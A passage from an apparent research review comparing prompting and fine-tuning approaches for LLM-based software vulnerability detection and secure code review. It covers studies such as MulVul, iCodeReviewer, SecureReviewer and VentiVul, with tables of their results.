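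No model found the cross-site scripting flaw in 90 attempts, although the prompt named the flaw in 36 of them. The plugin escapes the attacker's text (makes special characters harmless) and then rewrites the escaped text in a way that undoes the protection. The models that examined this code concluded that the escaping made it safe. The flaw also needs a setting that is off by default, so other models may have skipped that part of the plugin. For the models that looked at the right lines, directing attention was not enough. They needed the fact that later edits can undo escaping, or the habit of checking for it.

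### Worked examples

Taking examples from the CWE list goes back at least to Zhou, Zhang and Lo (2024), in *Large Language Model for Vulnerability Detection*. They added code examples of the 25 weakness types that MITRE ranked as most dangerous in 2022 and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable. Half of the 368 test functions were vulnerable. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 called every function safe, so its accuracy was 50%. The CWE examples raised this to 59.1%, but five randomly chosen training functions raised it to 61.4%, so the content of the examples probably didn't matter much for this model.

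The result was different for GPT-4, which the team tested on half of the functions to save money. Its accuracy was 60.3% with the plain prompt, 61.4% with five similar functions from the training data, and 75.5% with the examples of dangerous types. Those figures imply that, compared with the plain prompt, the examples of dangerous types nearly doubled the flaws it found, from 37 to 73 of 92, while false alarms rose only from 18 to 26. A lower threshold for raising alarms can't explain all of that gain, so GPT-4 did get better at telling flawed code from safe code. This is promising for weakness types that have a CWE entry and little else, but the test used only 184 functions, GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training, and the study doesn't report scores by type. In the later test of Llama 3.1 8B, examples that matched the flaw's type did no better than random ones.

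*The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Detection*, a master's thesis (Hannan, 2026), compares ways of choosing few-shot examples. One method retrieves the twenty most similar training functions. Hannan tested it on three models, and the table shows the accuracy of the strongest, GPT-5-mini, from a single run.

| Test set | Language | Test size | No examples | 20 random | 20 similar |
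|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, Python part | Python | 76 | 76.3% | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| NodeMedic | JavaScript | 189 | 75.7% | 79.4% | 78.8% |
| SVEN, C part | C/C++ | 90 | 53.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| PrimeVul | C/C++ | 200 | 53.5% | 56.0% | 55.5% |
| DiverseVul | C/C++ | 300 | 59.3% | 56.0% | 59.0% |

Similar examples clearly beat random ones only on the Python part of SVEN, by eight functions out of 76. Hannan concludes that similar examples help in Python and JavaScript but not in C and C++. The JavaScript evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 72.5% of the NodeMedic cases are vulnerable and a model can score 72.5% by flagging everything. The Python result may also be due to the amount of training data rather than the language. That part of SVEN has 684 training functions for four weakness types, or about 170 per type, so a search will nearly always find a closely related one. Someone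 reviewing code for a rare type would have far fewer examples to search. The DiverseVul experiment had only 200 training functions for 114 types, and similar examples did not help GPT-5-mini there. They did help Qwen2.5-Coder, whose accuracy rose from about 50% to 60% with random examples and 66% with similar ones.

Hannan's other method fills the prompt with functions that the model had previously got wrong. On four of the five test sets, this made Qwen2.5-Coder call every function vulnerable. Without examples, the model had called nearly everything in three of those sets safe, so its mistakes there were vulnerable functions, and a prompt full of them probably led it to call the others vulnerable too. Its F1 rose to 0.667 because it caught every vulnerable function, but it also raised a false alarm on every safe one, and its accuracy was exactly 50%.

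Hannan also estimated how much each prompt token contributed to Qwen's answers when the prompt included similar examples. Between 40% and 52% of the fifty most influential tokens came from the examples, and under 2% came from the flawed part of the code, even when the answer was right. Such estimates are imperfect, and the flawed tokens make up a tiny part of a prompt with twenty functions. Many flaws also consist of a missing check, which has no tokens to measure. Still, the result fits the suspicion that examples often work by showing a model how a dataset uses its labels.

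### Explanations of past vulnerabilities

A labeled example leaves the model to work out why the code is unsafe. Vul-RAG, a system by Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), stores explanations of past vulnerabilities instead. For each one, a language model reads the code and its fix, then records the code's purpose and behavior, the cause of the flaw, and how the developers fixed it.

When new code arrives, Vul-RAG finds records about code with a similar purpose and behaviour. For each record, the model checks whether the new code has the same cause of vulnerability and whether it already contains the fix. Code that has the cause but not the fix counts as vulnerable. Checking for the fix helps the model tell vulnerable code from its patched version, because a code search would retrieve the same neighbours for both. Vul-RAG's developers reported gains that Hannan describes as sizable.

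In principle this could help with rare weakness types, because the search doesn't depend on the type, and a record about one program can apply to a flaw with a different label in another. But someone must already have found a flaw with the same cause. VulInstruct relies on the same idea, and its rules from past fixes seemed to help on PrimeVul's rarer types.

*MulVul* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) retrieves labelled code with added plain-language comments and divides the work by family of weakness. A "router" prompt gives the model the function and similar past functions, and the model picks the three most likely of ten families, such as memory errors or injection. Each family has its own "detector" prompt, which the model then uses to name the exact type. Each detector prompt includes examples of flaws from its own family, safe functions, and flaws from other families that could be confused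 with its own. All of these prompts run on GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote them repeatedly, and the team kept the versions that scored best on labelled data.

The team tested MulVul on PrimeVul, where it had to choose among 130 types, and gave every type equal weight in the score. MulVul's F1 was 34.8%, against 24.6% for the best fine-tuned system and 3.9% for GPT-4o with a plain prompt. Removing parts of the system lowered the score as follows:

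- Without retrieval, it fell to 21.8%.
- With hand-written prompts instead of the rewritten ones, it fell to 22.8%.
- Without the division into router and detectors, it fell to 28.6%.

Retrieval and wording therefore mattered more than the division of labour. The rewritten router prompt contains facts that the hand-written one lacks, such as the difference between an injection flaw, where the attacker's text runs as code, and an input flaw, where it only corrupts data. It also includes an instruction to answer "benign" unless the model finds a strong match. Even the version without retrieval used prompts that the team had tuned on labelled functions, so the plain GPT-4o prompt was the only version of MulVul that used no labelled examples. The system needs one router call and three detector calls per function, and its average precision was still only 28%.

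### Instructions on how to reason

Security experts look for the point where data from outside reaches a dangerous operation. Nong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and Improving Prompting Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Analysis*, wrote prompts that teach models to do the same. Each prompt contains ten flawed examples, two for each of five memory-related weakness types, and safe examples for balance. Most of the flawed examples are adapted from the CWE website, and all of them have a short written analysis. In one, a loop copies offers into a fixed-size array. The analysis traces only the number of offers, from the program's input to the line that writes to the array, where nothing checks that the offers fit.

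The experiments used ten models from 2023 and 2024. For each test set, the table gives the highest F1 that any model reached with four standard prompting methods and with the new prompts.

| Test code | Best standard prompt | Best prompt with flaw analyses |
|---|---|---|
| VulChecker | 54.6% | 62.7% |
| BigVul and CVEfixes | 48.6% | 61.5% |
| PrimeVul, a few common types | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| 103 flaws published after October 2023 | 47.1% | 48.7% |

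The last row matters most because the other datasets are old enough to have been in the models' training data. On flaws published after every model's training cutoff, the gain was less than two points. That test set is balanced, so flagging everything would score 66.7%, higher than any model scored.

The flaw analyses seem to have helped Claude 3 Sonnet tell flawed functions from their fixed versions, although its F1 rose only from 43.3% to 44.0%. With a plain prompt, it flagged 39 of the 103 flawed functions and 38 of the 103 fixed ones, which is no better than guessing. With the analyses, it flagged 33 flawed functions and 14 fixed ones, so it found slightly fewer flaws but raised far fewer false alarms. Most of the other models improved less on these flaws.

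Nong and colleagues also tried giving the models only a description of the reasoning steps, with no worked analyses. This often did worse than a plain prompt, and on the newer flaws GPT-4o scored 37.5% with both, so the improvement came from the worked analyses. A team could write two analyses for a rare type in an afternoon, using MITRE's sample code if there is any, which makes this one of the easier ideas to try on rare types. The newer flaws all belong to five common memory-related types, so the experiment tests the models on familiar mistakes in new code. Fine-tuning didn't help on the newer flaws either. The same study fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on 330,492 functions, and it scored 46.3%, against 47.1% for the original model.

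### Rule sheets

A rule sheet goes further and lists the signs of a flaw and similar-looking patterns that are safe. Cázares (2026), in *Routing Ceilings Are Domain-Independent*, wrote such sheets for problems of increasing complexity. A hard-coded credential is visible in one line, while identifying improper access control (CWE-284) requires knowing who should have access. The hardest case was the "N+1 query", in which a program queries its database again for every item in a list. This is a performance problem rather than a weakness type, so it provides little evidence about finding security flaws.

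The sheets worked very well on synthetic Python code. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, had an F1 of 28.6% on N+1 queries with a plain prompt and 96.8% with the sheet. Its F1 rose from 90.9% to 100% on credentials and from 85.7% to 100% on access control. Without a sheet, it did worse on the more complex problems, as Cázares had predicted, but Llama 3.3 70B did better on them.

Cázares then tested sheets for SQL injection (CWE-89) and path traversal (CWE-22) on code from real fixes in Python projects. The table shows F1 on each set of up to 30 snippets.

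| Model | Weakness | Plain prompt | Rule sheet | Revised sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | SQL injection | 61.5% | 48.9% | 41.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Path traversal | 64.3% | 58.0% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SQL injection | 63.4% | 50.0% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Path traversal | 71.8% | 66.7% | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL injection | 44.4% | 40.0% | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | Path traversal | 100.0% | 71.4% | – |

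The sheets made all three models worse on both weaknesses. One cause was that the models flagged any database query built from variables, even when the variables held fixed table names chosen by the developers. After Cázares revised the sheets to correct the errors found on real code, GPT-OSS-120B did even worse.

The samples are very small, and timeouts left some Gemma runs with even fewer snippets, so no single row is strong evidence. The consistent direction of the results is more persuasive, although the six results aren't independent because the three models judged the same snippets. The paper's conclusion reports a loss of up to 58 points against the plain prompt, but that figure compares synthetic code with real code that has a different type of weakness. On the same real code, the largest loss against the plain prompt was 29 points. Cázares, who works at Bytepro AI, concludes that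 training on a mix of synthetic and real code is a better remedy than rewriting prompts, but didn't test this.

The result is worrying for rare flaw types because a rule sheet for a type with no real examples has to come from textbook or synthetic code. VulInstruct's rules, which came from real fixes, did help. Where the rules came from may explain the difference, though the two studies used different models and languages.

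### Separating the effects, and the evidence on rare types

A test can distinguish better attention to flaws from more false alarms only if it includes safe code and gives the same hint with it. The tests of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 did this, and the added material improved both models' judgement rather than just making them flag more code. Cázares's real snippets also include safe code, but the sheets made the results on them worse. The tests on OpenStack, Qt and WordPress don't allow this distinction.

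It is harder to tell whether security knowledge in the prompt helps by directing the model's attention or by supplying facts it lacks. The ideal experiment would give a model the name of a flaw, an explanation of that flaw, or an equally long explanation of an unrelated flaw, and test each prompt on vulnerable-patched pairs. None of these studies included this experiment. No model found the flaw in the WordPress plugin even when the prompt named it, which suggests that some failures come from a missing fact. The form of the knowledge also matters, since VulInstruct's scores fell when raw CVE descriptions replaced its derived rules. MulVul's scores fell without retrieval, which is consistent with missing facts, but the retrieved functions also show the model how PrimeVul uses its labels, so the drop may have another cause.

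Of the experiments covered here, only MulVul's has scores by number of examples, and the numbers are hard to trust. Wu and colleagues report an F1 of about 48% on vulnerability types with fewer than 100 samples, nearly double that of the best fine-tuned system. Their appendix gives an average of 22.8% on types with fewer than 500 samples, against 9.5% for the best competitor. The percentages in the appendix imply 93 such types, 48 of which have fewer than 100 samples. If those 48 averaged 48%, the average over all 93 would be at least about 25% even if the rest scored zero, so the two figures can't both be plain averages over types.

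The team counts 201,166 samples by type, but PrimeVul has only 6,968 vulnerable functions, so most of the samples must be safe functions that carry a type label. If flaws make up the same share of every type, the 48 rarest types have about 62 vulnerable functions in total, just over one each, before any split into training and test data. One correct answer could then determine the score for a whole type.

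MulVul probably beats the fine-tuned systems on scarce types, since it leads on both measures. But that comparison is between complete systems, and the paper reports the effect of removing retrieval or rewriting the prompts only for all types together. The advantage on scarce types could therefore come from the added knowledge, the tuned prompts, or GPT-4o being a stronger model than the ones the other teams fine-tuned.

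## Two secure code review systems, one prompted and one fine-tuned

Two groups published secure code review systems in October 2025, and both complained that reviewers write too few comments about security to train on. Peng and colleagues, whose system runs inside Huawei, had senior developers write prompts instead. In *SecureReviewer*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched a large public collection of review comments for the few about security and fine-tuned small models on them. Each system beat the alternatives its developers tested, but neither team tested a strong version of the other's approach.

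### How iCodeReviewer works

For each flaw it reports, iCodeReviewer gives the weakness type, the line and a written comment. It works in four phases:

1. Feature extraction. A parser turns the code into a syntax tree. The system then lists the variables, functions and types in it, along with what it can infer about them, such as whether a value comes from an untrusted source. It records function calls, loops, arithmetic, and operations on pointers and arrays. Peng and colleagues kept only features that are visible in the syntax. A pointer dereference (using the memory address that a pointer holds) qualifies, but a check that the pointer is valid does not, because programmers write such checks in too many ways.
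2. Routing. Each weakness type has a "suspicious entity" and a "suspicious operation". For null pointer dereference, these are a pointer and a dereference of it. The system runs the prompts for a type only if the code contains a matching pair. If the code calls outside functions, the router fetches only the relevant ones, such as those that free memory when the type is double free.
3. Identification. The language model works through the prompts for each type that the router selected.
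4. Review. The model gets the code and the list of suspected flaws, explains each one, and drops those that no longer seem reasonable. It then writes a comment that puts the most severe flaws first.

Senior developers wrote 38 prompt sequences, which Peng and colleagues call "prompt experts". Each sequence starts with analysis prompts that ask for facts about the program and ends with a prompt that asks whether the flaw is present. For a memory leak, the first prompt asks what the outside functions do, the second asks for every path from the memory allocation to the end of the function, and the third asks whether the memory goes unreleased on any path. Sequences share analysis prompts, so adding a sequence for a new type of flaw mainly requires writing the final prompt and the pattern for the router.

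The paper lists 31 weakness types that the system covers. Eighteen are memory errors and seven are mistakes in arithmetic or in calculating sizes. The other six involve exposure of sensitive information, denial of service and injection.

For the harder types of flaw, the model judges a few simpler statements, and ordinary code combines the answers to decide whether the flaw exists. For example, integer overflow occurs when the result of a calculation is too large for its variable and wraps round to a small number. The model judges whether the program uses the result as an array index, pointer offset, loop bound, allocation size or copy length, and whether it checks the value of any of the operands. The system reports a flaw if the model judges that the program uses the result in one of these ways and doesn't check any operand.

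Suppose a program reads a count from a file into a 32-bit unsigned variable and allocates count × 16 bytes. If the count is 268,435,457, the product is 2³² + 16, which wraps around to 16. The program then allocates space for only one record and writes far past its end. The table shows how the rule applies to this program and three variations.

| Code | Result used as a size, index or bound? | Any operand checked? | Reported? |
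|---|---|---|---|
| Allocates count × 16 bytes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same, but first rejects counts above 1,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only prints count × 16 | No | No | No |
| Allocates width × height bytes after checking only the width | Yes | Yes | No |

The first three answers are right. The fourth misses a real flaw, since a huge height still causes an overflow. A model that reads "any" as "every" would report it. A check that is too loose, such as requiring the count to be above zero, also makes the rule miss the flaw. The rule's advantage is that it ignores the many calculations whose results can't corrupt memory.

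### Test results and production use

Peng and colleagues tested the system on code from past reviews at the company. The test set contained 345 programs in which developers had found a security flaw and 337 that had received warnings the developers judged to be false. The latter are probably harder to recognize as safe than randomly chosen code. About half of all the programs were in C or C++, and the rest were in Java, Python and Shell.

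Company policy ruled out closed models, so iCodeReviewer runs on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The team compared it with plain prompts, prompts that listed the weakness types of concern, and two fine-tuned review models. They ran both kinds of prompt on Qwen 2.5 and on a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The reported recall figures imply 351 labelled flaws, so some programs had more than one. For the last column, three engineers judged whether each comment described the flaw identified by the reviewer with full accuracy.

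| Approach | Flaws found (of 351) | Precision | F1 | Fully accurate comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer (fine-tuned) | 1 | 100% | 0.57% | 0.3% |
| T5-Review (fine-tuned) | 10 | 94.3% | 5.37% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, plain prompt | 145 | 73.6% | 45.59% | 21.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, list of types | 108 | 62.5% | 39.04% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, plain prompt | 166 | 67.2% | 48.43% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, list of types | 154 | 54.8% | 45.25% | 21.7% |
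| iCodeReviewer, simple questions in place of expert prompts | 152 | 75.3% | 47.17% | – |
| iCodeReviewer | 220 | 75.5% | 63.98% | 53.9% |

iCodeReviewer found 54 more flaws than the best plain prompt, with higher precision. It also placed 167 of the 351 flaws within one line of the right location, compared with 132 for the best alternative. These gains are too large to be luck, though current models are much stronger than the two base models and may gain less from expert prompts.

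The list of types lowered F1 for both base models, but the engineers rated the comments it produced as more useful. They called 60% of Qwen's comments misleading with the list, compared with 76% without it. Peng and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which the plain prompt gets a higher F1 but also produces more misleading comments. It is unclear why the plain prompt would then also have higher precision.

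The way the team calculated precision may explain this. They averaged precision over weakness types, weighting each type by how often it occurs in the test data. Under the usual formula, a false alarm for a type that never occurs doesn't lower the score. With a plain prompt, a model can name any CWE type, so many of its false alarms will have no effect. With the list, its false alarms fall on types that do occur, so they lower the score. If this is right, the engineers' ratings are a better guide than F1 to what a developer would experience.

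The study's most informative test removed the system's expert prompts. The team kept the router but replaced each prompt sequence with a single question about whether the flaw exists, and F1 fell from 63.98% to 47.17%. Removing only the analysis prompts lowered F1 by less than two points, and removing only the separate statements lowered it by less than four. The experts' knowledge clearly matters, but neither part alone accounts for most of the gain. Perhaps either can make up for the loss of the other.

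Peng and colleagues never tested the system with only the router removed. They argue that the list prompts show how it would do without the router, but those prompts also lack the expert sequences. The version with simple questions beat the list prompt by eight points on the same base model, so routing and asking about one type of flaw at a time probably help somewhat.

The team then used iCodeReviewer for a week on two production lines and measured the share of its comments that developers accepted. Peng and colleagues report these rates before and after the change:

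| Production line | Previous tool | iCodeReviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1, C/C++ | 49% | 84% |
| Line 1, Java | 39% | 71% |
| Line 2, C/C++ | 19% | 26% |

The team suspects the model did worse on the second line because that line makes more complicated software for a single domain. The prompts and weakness types were the same on both lines, so the low rate suggests the model may do worse on unfamiliar code. The paper doesn't report how many comments any of these rates are based on. Acceptance also doesn't measure missed flaws, and a tool can raise its acceptance rate by reporting only the obvious ones.

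### Whether iCodeReviewer's results apply to scarce types

The models that scored 0.57% and 5.37% had not trained specifically on security, so their scores are weaker support than they appear for the claim by Peng and colleagues that fine-tuned review models adapt slowly to new security issues.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, trained CodeReviewer on pull requests (proposed changes) in nine programming languages. It has 223 million weights, less than 1/300 as many as the Qwen model that iCodeReviewer uses. It learned to reconstruct damaged code changes and comments, and to write the comments a reviewer might leave, which are often about style or structure. T5-Review, from *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation* (2022), reads a single Java method and writes a similar comment, but only 181 of the 682 test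 programs were in Java.

One of Peng's examples is a C function with three flaws, including a buffer that it never releases when an error occurs. CodeReviewer commented, "Please remove this blank line." The model had learned to imitate ordinary reviewers, who often write comments like that. Neither review model names weakness types, so the team used Qwen to assign types to the models' comments.

The benchmark in *SeRe* has a similar problem. It measured how close generated comments came in meaning to 4,788 real review comments about security. CodeReviewer scored 22%, while prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 38% to 40%. The prompts told the large models to write only about security, but the review models got no such instruction. CodeReviewer had scored 23% on its own general test data, so it was hardly worse at security than at ordinary review. Two other review models fell from 28% and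 30% on general review to about 16% on security. Adding two worked examples to the prompt didn't help the large models.

SecureReviewer reports that CodeReviewer reached an F1 of 59% after training on about 4,000 security examples. That test was quite different from Peng's, so the two scores aren't comparable. But the result suggests that CodeReviewer failed at Huawei mainly because it had never been trained on the task, not because fine-tuning can't work.

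There are other reasons to doubt that iCodeReviewer's results say much about scarce types. The test set's flawed programs fall into these groups:

| Category | Flawed programs |
|---|---|
| Memory security | 231 |
| Exposure of sensitive information | 51 |
| Injection | 31 |
| Denial of service | 23 |
| Number processing | 9 |

The number-processing category, which contains the integer overflow rule, has only nine programs across seven weakness types. Peng and colleagues report no results by category. Their scores weight each type by its frequency, so the nine programs can change overall recall by only about 2.6 points, and the system could have missed all of them and still come out far ahead.

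The experts also relied on examples, choosing the router's features by studying both the definitions of the weakness types and instances in Huawei's code. The paper doesn't say whether those instances were separate from the test programs, which also came from the company's past reviews. If they overlapped, the scores are too high. Even if they didn't, the experts knew what these flaws looked like in Huawei's code, which nobody knows for a type that has just appeared.

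Cázares's rule sheets helped only on synthetic code, whereas the Huawei prompts, written by people who had seen real cases, raised scores on real code. The studies differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but the contrast fits the idea that experts need to read at least a few real examples to write effective prompts. If so, prompting would still have an advantage for flaw types with few known examples, because fine-tuning usually needs far more.

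Peng and colleagues say that the system could easily cover new issues if someone added prompts for them, but they didn't test this. They could have left out one type of issue, asked an expert to write its sequence from the definition alone, and measured the hours spent and the flaws found.

### How SecureReviewer gets its training data

Liu and colleagues used the collection behind CodeReviewer, which has about 138,000 review comments. They searched it in two ways:

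1. Keywords. They used lists of security terms from earlier work by Yu and colleagues, such as "race condition", and found 10,840 candidate comments. GPT-4o read each one with its code change and judged whether the comment really reflected the security issue, which left 1,995.
2. Similar meaning. A comment can describe a flaw without any of the usual terms. The team turned each comment and each description in a developer-oriented section of the CWE list into a vector (a list of numbers that represents meaning). They kept the pairs above a similarity threshold and had GPT-4o filter them in the same way, which left 2,771.

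After removing duplicates, 4,089 comments remained, about 3% of the collection. *SeRe* found a similar share, 4%, in a hand-checked sample of 3,727 comments, though its definition included stability problems. Both shares are well above the 1% that Peng and colleagues cite.

The paper describes the number 2,771 inconsistently. The method section gives it as the number of comments left after GPT-4o's filtering, but the cost section gives it as the number GPT-4o had to judge. If the cost section is right, the team apparently kept every candidate from the semantic search, and more than half of the data would be noisier than the description suggests.

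Liu and colleagues then merged similar types and moved those with few examples into related ones, which gave seven groups. They added 585 code changes that had received no review comments and labelled them "non-issue".

| Group | Examples of what it covers | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | SQL and command injection | 819 |
| Access control and information security | Improper access, cross-site scripting, encryption | 795 |
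| State management | Denial of service | 740 |
| Non-issue | Changes without a review comment | 585 |
| Exception handling | Crashes | 532 |
| Type and data handling | Integer overflow | 499 |
| Concurrency | Race conditions, deadlocks | 412 |
| Resource management | Buffer overflow, use after free, resource leaks | 292 |

The largest group has fewer than three times as many samples as the smallest, compared with a ratio of 166 to 1 in Li and Bui's merged collection. This balance comes from merging weakness types into groups, which is sensible for training a model but a poor way to study scarcity. A type with five comments is now part of a group of several hundred, so the paper can't show how the model does on that type.

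Some groups are also only loosely related to security. The state management group includes the CWE categories for documentation issues, excessive complexity and bad coding practices, so many of its 740 comments may be ordinary complaints about code quality. The non-issue label can be wrong too, since reviewers often miss flaws and a change without a comment isn't necessarily safe.

Real comments are often vague, so GPT-4o rewrote each one in four parts: the security type, the cause, the likely impact and advice on a fix. Two experts checked 351 of the rewritten comments and accepted 95%. They also went through the 262 test comments about flaws and improved 83. The GPT-4o calls cost about $46, and the checking took about 185 hours of expert time.

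### Training and retrieval

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three open code models with about seven billion weights each, using LoRA. In ordinary training, every token of the target comment counts equally. The team gave extra weight to two kinds of token: names from the code change that the comment mentions, and the tokens of the security type. If P(x) is the probability the model gives to the correct next token x, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

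L = −[Σ log P(x) over all tokens + 2 × Σ log P(x) over code names + 5 × Σ log P(x) over type tokens]

A code name therefore counts three times as much as an ordinary token, and a type token counts six times as much. Suppose a comment has 150 tokens, of which six are code names and four state the type. With equal weights, the type tokens would carry 4/150 of the total weight, or 2.7%. Now they carry 24/(140 + 18 + 24), or 13%. A wrong type adds much more to the loss, which makes sense because the rest of the comment depends on the type.

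The system also uses retrieval, drawing on 261 example comments that the team wrote based on the training data. The fine-tuned model first drafts a review. The system takes the security type from that draft and uses a word-matching search to find the example comment of that type whose code is most similar to the code under review. The model then writes its final review with that example in the prompt. The final review keeps the draft's security type, so retrieval can improve the explanation but can't correct a wrong type.

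### SecureReviewer against prompted models

The test set has 300 code changes. The detection score is the F1 for choosing among the seven security groups and "non-issue". The team designed SecureBLEU to measure comment quality. Half of the score reflects how closely the wording matches the reference comment and whether the type is right, and the other half is the share of the reference's security terms that appear in the generated comment. The last column shows SecureBLEU after the team added a retrieved model comment to the prompt.

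| Model | Set-up | Detection F1 | SecureBLEU | SecureBLEU with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 46.2 | 15.8 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 52.8 | 19.5 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 53.2 | 19.3 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prompted | 53.3 | 21.8 | 25.6 |
| CodeReviewer | Fine-tuned on the same data | 59.0 | 21.3 | – |
| LlamaReviewer | Fine-tuned on the same data | 61.5 | 24.6 | – |
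| SecureReviewer (DeepSeek-Coder) | Fine-tuned | 71.6 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| SecureReviewer (Qwen2.5-Coder) | Fine-tuned | 71.6 | 29.2 | 28.8 |
| SecureReviewer (CodeLlama) | Fine-tuned | 72.0 | 29.7 | 29.3 |

The three versions of SecureReviewer score at least 18 points higher on detection than any prompted model, and the other two fine-tuned models score at least about 6 and 8 points higher. Most of SecureReviewer's lead comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which raised the Qwen model from 38.6 to 68.8. The weighted loss added another 2.8 points for Qwen but only 0.9 for CodeLlama. With 300 test cases, such small gains could be due to chance, though the loss helped all three models.

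The test favours fine-tuning in some of the same ways as the earlier head-to-head comparisons. The team invented the eight labels, so a model has to learn how they distinguish "state management" from "resource management". The fine-tuned models learned from 4,074 labelled examples, while the prompted models had none. The prompt printed in the paper doesn't list the labels, although the prompted models' scores suggest that they got the list in some form. Liu and colleagues also split the data by type and don't say that they kept projects separate, so the code changes used for training and testing may come from the same projects.

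Only 38 of the 300 changes have no security issue, so the test mainly measures whether a model can classify a flaw that is very likely there. In a real project nearly all changes are safe, and the paper doesn't report how often SecureReviewer would raise a false alarm on them.

Prompted models did better on comment quality than the paper's summary suggests. SecureReviewer's reported 19% lead over the best competitor excludes prompted models with retrieval. With one retrieved comment in its prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 29.3, the same as the best complete version of SecureReviewer. That comment came from a library of 261, about a sixteenth as many as the fine-tuned models trained on. Some of the gain from retrieval probably came from copying the format and vocabulary of the references, but the fine-tuned models had learned those too. Retrieval didn't reliably help the fine-tuned models.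 The team thinks this is because they had already learned what the examples contain and had been trained on prompts without examples.

SecureBLEU agrees fairly well with human judgement. Two engineers rated SecureReviewer's comments, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with SecureBLEU and 0.40 with a standard word-overlap score. The ratings averaged about 4 out of 5, but the engineers rated only SecureReviewer's comments, so there is no human comparison with Claude or GPT-4o.

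Liu and colleagues chart their results by group. SecureReviewer beat the other models in most groups but did worse on state management and resource management than on the rest. Results on concurrency improved a lot, but it remained hard. Resource management is the smallest group and state management is one of the largest, so the number of examples can't fully explain the weaker results. The team notes that these flaws depend on how a program behaves over time, which a short code change often doesn't show. They also found that the model sometimes reacted to surface cues, such as the word "mutex" (a lock that keeps threads from interfering with each other), without analyzing whether the code was wrong.

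### What a new weakness type would cost

To add a type of flaw to iCodeReviewer, an expert has to describe the suspicious entity and operation, write the final prompt and perhaps split it into statements. For hard-coded credentials, which the system doesn't cover, the entity could be a fixed piece of text, the operation could be passing it to a login function, and the statements could be that the text is a real secret and that the code isn't a test. This looks like a day or two of work, but Peng and colleagues don't report how long any of their 38 sequences took. The sequences also need maintenance, and each new type adds model calls on the code that triggers it.

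SecureReviewer would need new labelled comments. Liu and colleagues found 4,089 security comments among 138,000, so a type of flaw that accounts for 1% of security comments would yield about 41. A 1% share is realistic for some known types, since arithmetic problems and type confusion each made up less than 2% of the security comments in *SeRe*'s hand-checked sample. To collect 292, the size of Liu and colleagues' smallest group, they would have to search about a million comments. If two experts both checked the same 300 comments at the team's rate of 8 to 10 minutes each, they would spend 80 to 100 hours in total. A type that MITRE added last month may have no comments yet.

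Generated examples could shorten the wait, as they did for Li and Bui's team. SecureReviewer might also handle some new types without retraining, because its groups are broad enough that a new kind of injection flaw, for example, would fit under input validation. Liu and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

A later system combines the two approaches. In *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) used a conventional analysis tool with hand-written rules to find the suspicious lines, then fine-tuned small models to explain them. Their data cover 22 weakness types, with as few as nine vulnerable functions each. After fine-tuning, the best model's verdicts were right 96.6% of the time, up from 4.8%. Every test prompt already contained the verdict, the weakness type and the evidence, so the model learned to put a known answer into the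 required format, and its score doesn't measure detection. The hand-written rules cover only eight classes of weakness, so each new class would still need an expert, as it does at Huawei.

An expert's time is more useful for some types of flaw than for others. iCodeReviewer's router is triggered by features present in the code, but flaws such as incorrect authorization often consist of a missing permission check. Sensitive operations could trigger the router instead, but these differ from project to project. None of the system's 31 types concerns access control, while SecureReviewer's dataset includes 795 comments about access control and information security. Reviewers who know a project notice missing permission checks, and their comments may be the easiest place to learn what such flaws look like.

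## Tests on code the models have rarely or never seen

Huawei's developers accepted far fewer of iCodeReviewer's comments on one production line than on the other, and the team blamed that line's specialised software. More generally, people often say that language models do worse on code unlike their training data.

Test material can be new to a model in two ways. A flaw may have become public after the model's training data ended, even if the program containing it, such as the Linux kernel, is common in that data. Or the code, whatever its age, may be of a kind that was scarce in the training data, such as a chip design or a company's in-house library. The first is much easier to test because it only requires checking whether the flaw became public after the training data ended.

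### Flaws disclosed after the training data

In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse built a test called VentiVul from 100 Linux and 100 Chromium vulnerabilities. All 200 became public on or after 1 May 2025, when every language model in the study had already been released.

They used VentiVul in two ways. The whole-file test gives a detector every function in the source files that the fixes changed, one at a time, for a total of 13,326 functions, about 2% of them vulnerable. The pair test uses only the 263 vulnerable functions and their patched versions.

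Lu and Lagaisse tested two trained detectors, ReVeal, which reads a graph of the code's structure, and LineVul, a fine-tuned version of CodeBERT. They trained each one separately on four older datasets. They also prompted four open-weight language models. The table shows some of the results as percentages. A vulnerability counts as found if the detector flagged at least one of its flawed functions.

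| Detector | F1, whole files | Vulnerabilities found | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul, trained on Devign | 3.93 | 100 | 0 |
| LineVul, trained on BigVul | 6.87 | 38 | 2.28 |
| ReVeal, trained on BigVul | 8.65 | 27.03 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B, zero-shot | 3.09 | 5 | 1.14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, zero-shot | 3.72 | 9 | 3.04 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, zero-shot | 4.29 | 34 | 5.70 |
| Mistral Small 24B, zero-shot | 4.07 | 20 | 4.18 |
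| Mistral Small 24B, few-shot | 5.36 | 46 | 5.75 |

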